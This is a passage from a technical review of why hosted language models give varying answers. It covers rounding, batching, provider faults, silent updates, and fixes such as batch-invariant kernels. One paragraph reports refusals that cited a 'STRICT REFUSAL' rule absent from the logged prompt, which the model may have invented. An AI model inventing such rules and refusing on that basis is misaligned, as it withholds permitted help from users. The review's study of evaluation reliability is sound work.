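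Repeated calls narrow the possible causes a little. If the user sends the prompt 50 times an hour and gets the same mix of answers all day, ordinary variation between requests could explain why the answers differ. If one answer appears in 45 of 50 calls before noon and 5 of 50 afterward, and stays rare for weeks, something lasting has changed. The cause could still be a new model, new hardware, a coarser number format or a different setting.

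Benchmark scores have the same problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that if a provider doesn't disclose its temperature, a low score could come from a high temperature or from a cheaper model served under the same name.

A user can run a trusted copy of an open-weight model and compare its outputs with the host's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this comparison. A mismatch shows that the service differs from the copy, but the cause could be quantized weights, a hidden system prompt or a different model. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for GPT-4o or Claude because their weights are private.

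### Ten calls at temperature 0

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs still varied at temperature 0, though less than at higher temperatures. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five hosted models on eight multiple-choice tasks, sending every question ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The table gives the share of questions that got the same final answer all ten times when the prompts included three or five solved examples.

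| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.0% | 98.4% | 84.8% |
| Logical deduction | 84.4% | 99.6% | 85.2% | 97.2% | 74.8% |
| Humorous edits of names | 66.0% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 94.4% | 70.4% |
| Public relations | 87.3% | 92.7% | 96.4% | 81.8% | 62.7% |
| European history | 94.5% | 81.2% | 82.4% | 73.3% | 55.2% |
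| Professional accounting | 91.1% | 66.7% | 89.0% | 69.5% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 62.8% | 63.2% | 58.8% | 66.4% | 12.0% |
| College mathematics | 89.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% | 25.0% | 7.0% |

The wording changed much more often. On the name-editing task, GPT-4o did not produce ten identical texts for any question, although its final answers agreed 95.2% of the time. All five models were more stable when they wrote shorter replies, which fits the controlled experiments. GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the most consistent model on college mathematics, but its median accuracy was only 38%.

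Atil and colleagues report in their abstract a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. For the best possible score, they counted a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and for the worst, only if all ten did. The gap is therefore the share of questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, which reached 72% for Mixtral on college mathematics.

The share of questions that get at least one right and one wrong answer over ten runs is a much looser measure than a flip rate between two runs. A question that a model answers correctly 90% of the time gets different grades in two runs with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one right and one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰, or 65%. The actual accuracy scores of the ten runs differed by at most about 15 points on any task.

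Atil and colleagues also ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without serving optimizations, and its outputs were deterministic. They suspect that batching, chunked prefill or prefix caching caused the variation on the hosted services. That is plausible, but their local test also removed every other feature of the hosts' stacks. They also warn that their software for extracting answers relies on many fixed rules, so a change in formatting could have been counted as a change of answer.

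Users can't turn off random sampling in some newer commercial models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI doesn't let users set GPT-5's temperature. In the paper's three runs of GPT-5 writing test cases for 43 software requirements, the success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the requirements. Sampling, the serving stack, or both could have caused this variation.

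### Sixteen calls on financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested models on three kinds of office work: answering questions about banks' annual reports using retrieved passages, writing SQL queries, and summarizing client messages in a fixed format. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, with fixed seeds. Qwen2.5 ran locally in Ollama, and the other models ran on IBM's cloud. Each cell gives the share of identical outputs at temperature 0, then at 0.2.

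| Model | Annual reports | SQL | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100%, 56.3% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100%, 87.5% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0%, 56.3% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3%, 25.0% | 100%, 100% | 87.5%, 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5%, 12.5% | 12.5%, 31.3% | 12.5%, 12.5% |

At temperature 0.2, SQL queries were more stable than answers about annual reports for all five models. Sixteen runs can't establish perfect consistency, since a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 80.6% according to Khatchadourian and Franco's confidence intervals.

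"LLM Output Drift" concludes that nondeterminism at 70 to 120 billion parameters is an emergent property of the architecture, and recommends 7- and 8-billion-parameter models for regulated work. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Its only 120-billion-parameter model was GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model that probably generated many more tokens before each answer. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts from a model almost twice that size by changing the kernels.

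Khatchadourian and Franco also say that consistent behaviour carries over between local and cloud servers, but they didn't run any model on both, so they couldn't check whether moving a model changes its answers. Nicholson compared a hosted GPT-4o mini with a different model run locally, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hosting either.

Their load test is also weak. Qwen2.5 produced identical texts with 1, 4 and 16 simultaneous requests, and they infer that banks can process requests in parallel without adding variation. But the average response time for questions about annual reports rose from 2.8 to 14.4 seconds. One would expect such an increase if Ollama mostly queued the requests instead of batching them, in which case the arithmetic would hardly have changed.

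### What providers say about repeatability

As of June 2026, OpenAI's guide *Advanced usage* tells developers to reuse the same seed and parameters for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. A seed fixes the random draws in sampling, but not the order in which numbers are added. Replies can also carry a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind the service. According to OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the fingerprint changes when the user changes the request parameters or OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. OpenAI describes the chance of different replies under a matching seed and fingerprint as "small". Microsoft's *reproducible output* page, which covers the same two controls, describes some variation under those conditions as "not uncommon".

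A changed fingerprint is useful evidence that the configuration has changed, but a matching one doesn't guarantee the same arithmetic. The seed parameter may also be phased out. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI marks it as deprecated in the Chat Completions interface and doesn't offer it in the newer Responses interface.

Other providers are similarly cautious. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* notes that Google describes its outputs as mostly deterministic and that Anthropic recommends sampling several times to check for consistency.

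### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is unusual because the provider itself explains why answers got worse. Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Three faults overlapped between August and early September 2025.

From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens, and got worse answers. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users fared much worse than others.

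A misconfiguration on August 25 caused TPU servers to sometimes assign high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Responses to English prompts could include Thai or Chinese characters, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors.

A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration when Claude generated text. Claude calculates token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different operations could identify different tokens as the most probable. For example, if the top token had a probability of 0.901, BF16 would round it to 0.9023. If one operation used the rounded value as the cutoff and another compared the unrounded value with it, the top token would fail the test.

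Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects it affected some requests to two other models.

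Ordinary rounding mostly swaps tokens with nearly equal probabilities, so the replacement usually makes sense. The compiler bug could drop the most probable token even when its lead was large, and the misconfiguration could promote a token with very low probability. But a user who sees one changed answer can't easily tell which of these caused it, especially since the compiler bug also depended on batch size and could affect one request but not an identical one.

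Anthropic found the faults hard to detect too. Its benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. A benchmark would also miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests because accuracy would fall by at most 0.8 points, while the standard error on a 500-question benchmark with 86% accuracy is about 1.6 points.

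Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this claim, and the claim doesn't rule out small rounding differences from changing batches.

### Different hosts for the same weights

Many companies may host the same open-weight model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers on one routing platform hosted DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Prices were fairly similar, but speed, maximum prompt length, supported features and error handling varied more. They did not test whether the hosts gave equivalent answers, but a shorter prompt limit or a missing feature can change an application's output even when the model's arithmetic is the same.

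Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tests the output of other hosts. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it says that its K2 model performs inconsistently across vendors. The verifier replays a fixed set of prompts and checks tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, the test compares the host's behaviour with a stored baseline from Moonshot's own service.

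One score measures whether the host calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot:

F1 = 2 × (prompts where both call a tool) / (Moonshot's total + the host's total).

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* page lists results for K2 Thinking from November 15, 2025, at a temperature of 1.0. One score, F1, measures how closely a host matches Moonshot in which prompts lead to a tool call. If Moonshot calls a tool on 1,286 prompts, a host does so on 1,300, and they overlap on 1,200, the F1 is 0.93. Another score is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. At a temperature of 1.0, even two runs on one server would disagree on some prompts, so the F1 between two such runs is needed as a baseline before attributing an F1 below 1 to the host.

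vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives an idea of the size of normal variation. On 4,000 requests, Moonshot's standard service made 1,286 tool calls and its Turbo service made 1,301, all in the correct format. The net difference was 0.4% of requests, though more individual decisions may have changed. A first attempt to run the model in vLLM did so much worse that the post calls it "broken". A large rise in format errors is a sign of a software fault, since rounding has little reason to favour malformed commands.

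Moonshot released a broader set of checks with its K2.6 model and described them in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The announcement attributes a significant portion of the earlier complaints about benchmark scores to wrong decoding parameters, which is consistent with what Pape and colleagues found about engine defaults. Moonshot then found further, widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. One of the new checks uses long answers to competition mathematics problems because short tests can miss cache bugs and damage from quantization. The announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own service, though Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of other vendors. Independent results would be more convincing because Moonshot competes with those vendors and uses its own service as the standard.

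### Updates without notice

Providers also change models and servers over time. According to Google's Vertex AI documentation, quoted in *Silent Updates* (2026), an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model. An application that uses the alias can therefore switch models without a change to its code.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve a model) from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requests a single token, records its probabilities and looks for a departure from the recent pattern. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (15%). Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A suspected change could come from new weights, a new kernel or a new number format, and the method does not distinguish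 between them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper method that needs only the output text and has been run on 131 endpoints. The method searches for prompts on which a tiny change in the model strongly affects the mix of outputs. Such prompts are probably also sensitive to rounding, so a detector has to measure how much their outputs normally vary before it can recognise an update.

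Some differences affect safety. The forum post *the name is not the model* compares two routes to the same named model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged prompt. A hidden prompt could have supplied the rule, or the model could have invented it.

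*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) examines the documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies to see whether the public can connect a safety evaluation to the system that users reach. None of the 13 did all three of the following: consistently identify the version evaluated, show users which version was running, and explain when a change would lead to a new evaluation. *Silent Updates* reports that seven of the nine providers it reviewed publish numerical safety results, so the main problem is linking those results to the running service.

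The audit also compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3 and included 30 days of deterministic probes to a service. Behaviour varied between endpoints and over time, but the abstract gives no rates or number of repeats, so the variation can't be compared with the flip rates from controlled experiments. According to the audit, outsiders can't cleanly attribute these differences to a particular mechanism.

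GPT-4o's 50% agreement on college mathematics is direct evidence that a leading commercial model of 2024 gave changing answers under real traffic, which no experiment on a private server could have provided. But only OpenAI could determine how much of the variation came from rounding, and how much from mixed hardware, different settings or a fault.

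## Tests of remedies and what they cost

Operators who run their own servers can remove much of the variation from rounding. Researchers have tested four ways to do it: adding numbers in a fixed order, calculating with more digits, rechecking tokens that nearly tied, and training the model to produce fewer near-ties.

### Fixing the order of addition

For normalisation, a batch-invariant kernel processes each token's whole vector on one core, even when other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, it uses the same tile size and hardware instruction for every batch size, and it doesn't split the sums.

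The attention kernel fixes the size of each piece of the KV cache instead of the number of pieces. With pieces of 256 tokens, a request with 1,000 cached tokens always gets pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232. An ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 at one load and two of 500 at another. The engine also has to store the new keys and values before attention runs, so that 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones form the same four blocks of 32 as 128 tokens processed together.

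These remedies are all slower than ordinary kernels, which split sums to keep the whole GPU busy. Thinking Machines Lab released the first batch-invariant kernels for language models in September 2025, and Willison (2025) notes that the accompanying code ran Qwen3-8B deterministically under vLLM. LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on that work later the same month. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that this kind of remedy slows generation about twofold. Chu and colleagues timed SGLang's version on an NVIDIA A6000 with eight requests per batch and found overheads of 129% and 143%, so generation took more than twice as long. Rane measured a slowdown of only about 4% with vLLM 0.33.0.

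Better software probably explains some of that improvement, but the tests also differed in batch size. Rane's server handled up to 128 requests at once, enough to keep a GPU busy without splitting sums, while small batches like those of Chu and colleagues slow down the most. Rane also shared the GPU with other jobs and calls the 4% figure indicative. Other speed features still worked in batch-invariant mode, where inference ran 1.90 times as fast as the reference with 8-bit weights and 1.23 times as fast with prefix caching.

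Batch-invariant kernels remove only one cause of changed answers. In Rane's experiment, 8-bit formats still flipped more than 3% of the grades. A different GPU may need another tile size or instruction, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the batch-invariant option didn't prevent changes on an A100. Two engines can each be repeatable and still disagree, because each fixes its own order of operations. Varying load causes the same problem on servers running on CPUs and TPUs, according to the Thinking Machines post quoted by Willison. A company that uses several kinds of chip would need suitable kernels for each, and its answers could still depend on which chip handled the request.

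### Storing 16 bits and calculating in 32

Running the whole model in FP32 makes rounding differences much smaller, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, works in three steps:

1. The engine loads the model's weights in FP32.
2. It converts the weights of the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) to BF16 and stores them in that format.
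3. When a layer runs, the engine converts that layer's weights back to FP32, does the multiplication in FP32 and moves on to the next layer.

The last conversion helps because the results of the sums keep 23 fraction bits instead of 7, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a much closer total. It doesn't restore any lost digits. A weight of 0.7 becomes 0.69921875 in BF16 and keeps that value in FP32.

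Yuan and colleagues tested LayerCast on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in six configurations, with two or four A100 GPUs and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | BF16 | FP32 | LayerCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.44 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| LiveCodeBench Easy | 1.69 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| LiveCodeBench Medium | 1.76 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
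| LiveCodeBench Hard | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of the texts differed between configurations, compared with more than 90% in BF16 on MATH500. LayerCast therefore makes changes rare but doesn't rule them out. Still, extra precision should help with more kinds of change than batch-invariant kernels do. Yuan and colleagues' FP32 results stayed almost constant across batch sizes and two GPU types, though they tested LayerCast only on A100s.

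LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32. It shrinks the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from 28 GB to 14 GB, but total memory use falls by less than half because the KV cache and other data also take up space.

Yuan and colleagues call LayerCast lightweight but give no figure for its speed. Chu and colleagues found that, on an A6000 GPU, it took 133% longer than BF16 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 345% to 374% longer with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. This slowdown makes LayerCast more suitable for checking a benchmark result than for serving users.

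### Rechecking only the close calls

At most steps, the top token's lead is far too large for rounding to overturn, so recalculating those steps has little benefit. Chu and colleagues' MarginGate method runs the ordinary BF16 batch and checks the logit margin at each step. If the margin is above a set threshold, the engine keeps the token. Otherwise, it repeats the step with a slower deterministic calculation. If the two results differ, the engine uses the deterministic token and replaces the keys and values stored for that position.

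If the threshold is 4, a token with a margin of 6 is accepted immediately, while one with a margin of 0.1 is recalculated. If the runner-up ranks first in the second calculation, it goes into the text instead.

Chu and colleagues tried several thresholds for each model on MATH500 and chose the lowest at which every output matched the deterministic reference. They compared their method's overhead with that of LLM-42, an earlier method that rechecks every token.

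| Model | Threshold | Steps rechecked | Added time, MarginGate | Added time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

Most of the tokens the engine rechecks have not changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, batching changed 0.48% of tokens, and the engine rechecked about 39 tokens for each one that changed. A threshold of 0.5 would cut the added time to 6.9%, but 2.5% of the texts would then differ.

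The one reasoning model needed so many rechecks that MarginGate added more time than LLM-42. This is unfortunate because repeatability is hardest to get in long chains of reasoning. The added time also rises with load. For Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 29.0% with 8 requests per batch to 73.6% with 64. Some of that time goes to restarting generation at each repair, which the prototype has to do because the serving software can't overwrite a single cache entry. A version built into the engine should be faster. An operator could also limit the extra work to the requests that need it, such as those from an evaluation team.

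The claim of 100% repeatability rests on a small test. The reported percentages are all consistent with 120 runs per setting, and zero failures in 120 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%. Chu and colleagues also applied the MATH500 thresholds to GSM8K, HumanEval and a set of chat prompts, but for those they report only the overhead, not repeatability.

Rounding alone doesn't easily explain the results at high thresholds. At a threshold of 8, 2.5% of the DeepSeek model's texts still differed from the reference, so at least one token with a margin above 8 must have changed. Such a token is about 3,000 times as likely as the next most likely one.

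### Training the model to hesitate less

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model instead of the server. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever the model's margin g fell below a target m:

penalty = max(0, m − g).

With a target of 1.5, a margin of 0.5 between the model's top two tokens incurs a penalty of 1.0, and a margin of 3 incurs none. The penalty applies whether or not either token is correct. An earlier version of the training raised the correct token's score instead. If that token ranked third or seventh, the training often raised it just enough to create a new near-tie.

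The target gap between the top two scores was twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured perturbations, enough to absorb shifts of that size in opposite directions. Training with this penalty reduced the share of changed texts on GSM8K from 53.8% to 38.1%, and the server ran no slower.

Accuracy, however, fell from 35.94% to 33.06%, a net loss of 38 correct answers out of 1,319 questions. That loss appears to outweigh the benefit. Rane found that about one in 17 changed texts also changed grade. If the same ratio held here, the training would have prevented grade changes on about 0.9% of the questions while lowering accuracy by 2.9 points. Smaller targets lowered accuracy less, by as little as 1.3 points, but also prevented fewer changes.

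The penalty also didn't help in the worst cases. The tokens that still changed had the same median margin as before, 0.125, because the hardware perturbations hadn't shrunk. Pairing the training with a method like MarginGate therefore saves little rechecking. The share of steps that needed rechecking fell from 8.0% to 6.5% with the largest target, but rose to 10.0% with a smaller one because a single token changed at an unusually wide margin.

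The benefit also didn't carry over to other tasks. A model trained on GSM8K was no more stable when writing code. All the trained models had fewer than 500 million parameters, and some, such as DistilGPT-2, didn't respond as expected. In one test, ordinary fine-tuning on text from the target domain, without a penalty term, cut token changes by 22% and improved the model's predictions, so an operator who already plans to fine-tune may gain some stability without doing anything more.

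### Deciding whether to accept a change

Whatever remedy they choose, operators still have to decide whether a new engine version or number format is safe to release. Rane built a command-line test, or gate, for this purpose. It compares the proposed configuration with several runs of the current one and applies two rules:

- The 90% interval for the change in accuracy must lie within one percentage point either way.
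- The excess flip rate, meaning flips beyond the noise floor, must be at most 0.5 points. The change passes if the upper confidence bound is at or below 0.5, fails if the lower bound is above it, and is otherwise inconclusive.

With ordinary kernels, both 8-bit formats passed the accuracy rule but failed the flip rule. Of the seven features that shouldn't affect the answers, two passed and five were inconclusive, even with 3,380 questions. An operator with a few hundred test prompts is therefore likely to get many inconclusive results at this tolerance.

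Rane then tested the gate on unaltered configurations. Each of three restarts of the reference was treated in turn as the proposed change, with the other two as the current configuration. The first and third restarts happened to differ in grade on only 25 questions (0.74%), while the second differed from them on an average of 1.70%. The second restart therefore had an excess of 0.96 points and failed the gate.

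A floor from one pair of runs can also be too high. When the third restart was the candidate, the floor came from the two runs that disagreed most (1.83%), and the excess was −0.68 points. A floor that high could hide real damage of similar size.

Rane advises using at least three runs of the current configuration, comparing every pair, and including runs with the requests reordered, since live traffic reorders them. The alternative is to test in batch-invariant mode, where the floor is zero and one run of each configuration is enough. In that mode, every unaltered configuration and all seven features passed, while both 8-bit formats failed.

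If the live server uses ordinary kernels, batch-invariant testing runs different code from the code that will serve users, and it could miss a bug like Anthropic's, which appeared only at certain batch sizes. The operator then needs a second comparison on the ordinary kernels, with a measured noise floor. For safety prompts, someone should also read the flipped replies and a sample of the others.

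### Are the proposed limits realistic?

Vitale suggests limiting flips to under 1% for safety workloads and to 3% to 5% for mathematics and chat. Vitale gives no limit for code, saying only that it tolerates FP8. The table compares these limits with Rane's measurements.

| Benchmark | Vitale's limit | Reordered requests | 8-bit formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3–5% | 1.31–1.59% | 2.48–2.53% |
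| MATH500 (mathematics) | 3–5% | 5.87–6.27% | 6.60–7.13% |
| HumanEval (code) | FP8 allowed | 0.41–1.42% | 2.64–4.88% |

The limit for mathematics is above the floor on GSM8K but below it on MATH500. An operator who tested only on MATH500 would therefore reject a server even if only the order of requests had changed, while one who tested only on GSM8K would accept an 8-bit cache, which Rane's gate rejects. No single limit for mathematics can work on both benchmarks. Limiting the excess over each benchmark's floor would avoid the false alarm on MATH500, but it is unclear from the slides whether Vitale's limits apply to all flips or only to the excess.

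The advice on code also looks too lenient. On HumanEval, both 8-bit formats flipped more answers than on GSM8K, and the 8-bit cache came close to the top of the range Vitale allows for mathematics.

For safety, the 1% limit is well above Kadadekar's manually corrected floor of about 0.16% for batching, although the most fragile model in the larger study exceeded the limit. Rates this low are hard to measure. With Vitale's 520 prompts, an operator could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1% only if at most one outcome flipped. The grader would also have to be very accurate, because by the earlier formula, mislabelling 0.5% of replies at random would by itself produce an apparent flip rate of about 1%.

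Vitale's own average rates for mathematics and safety are far above the limits, and even the lower rates at a temperature of 0.7 would exceed them. Either the typical infrastructure change is unacceptable or the measured rates contain a lot of noise, and we can't tell which without a noise floor. No floor has been measured for chat, so its 3% to 5% figure is a guess.

### Should outputs be repeatable at all?

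In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that repeatable answers are the wrong default. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a test that uses one fixed answer per prompt can't show how the rest are distributed. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of sampled replies to a prompt, a greedy test would probably give the same safe reply every time. A hundred sampled replies would have a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous one.

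They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility means that the answers vary but each kind of answer appears about as often as before. Semantic stability means that the wording may change while the meaning or outcome stays the same. They want operators to aim for distributional reproducibility and semantic stability, though they accept that debugging, regression tests and some kinds of reinforcement learning need bitwise determinism.

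In one experiment, researchers tested 17 models on four language-understanding tasks in their original form and in three reworded forms. They divided the average accuracy on the reworded versions by the accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means rewording did not lower average accuracy. Claude scored 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with a majority vote over ten sampled answers.

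This compares one answer with a vote among ten, and voting can help by itself. It doesn't test the effect of the kernels, because an operator could draw the same ten samples on a server with batch-invariant kernels. The results support sampling several answers, but they aren't evidence against repeatable arithmetic.

Yuan and colleagues' results support the underlying worry better. In FP32 with greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.33% on AIME in all six configurations. When they sampled 64 answers per problem, its average was between 53.4% and 55.6%. The greedy score was therefore repeatable but about 11 points below the model's sampled average. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars, and FP32 for anyone who can do only one greedy run.

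Rounding noise is a poor substitute for sampling, so none of this is a reason to keep it. Sampling picks a token with a probability of 20% one time in five, but rounding would almost never put that token ahead of a rival at 80%. The variation from server noise is therefore mostly limited to tokens that are nearly tied.

An operator can get both variety and repeatability by sampling with a recorded seed. Suppose "eggs" and "butter" each have a 50% chance of being the next word, and the engine picks "eggs" when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5. One seed might give 0.31 and another 0.73, so a test with many seeds shows both continuations in the right proportions. Anyone who wants to examine a particular reply can rerun its seed, but this works only if the probabilities are also the same. If a different batch moves the boundary from 0.500 to 0.499, a draw of 0.4995 gives "butter"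 instead of "eggs" despite the identical seed. Each request also needs its own stream of random numbers, or other users' requests could change which number it gets.

Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.7. In FP32, the model's average score was 11.46% in all six configurations, which would be very unlikely unless the same seeds had led to the same answers. In BF16, the average ranged from 9.38% to 11.25%.
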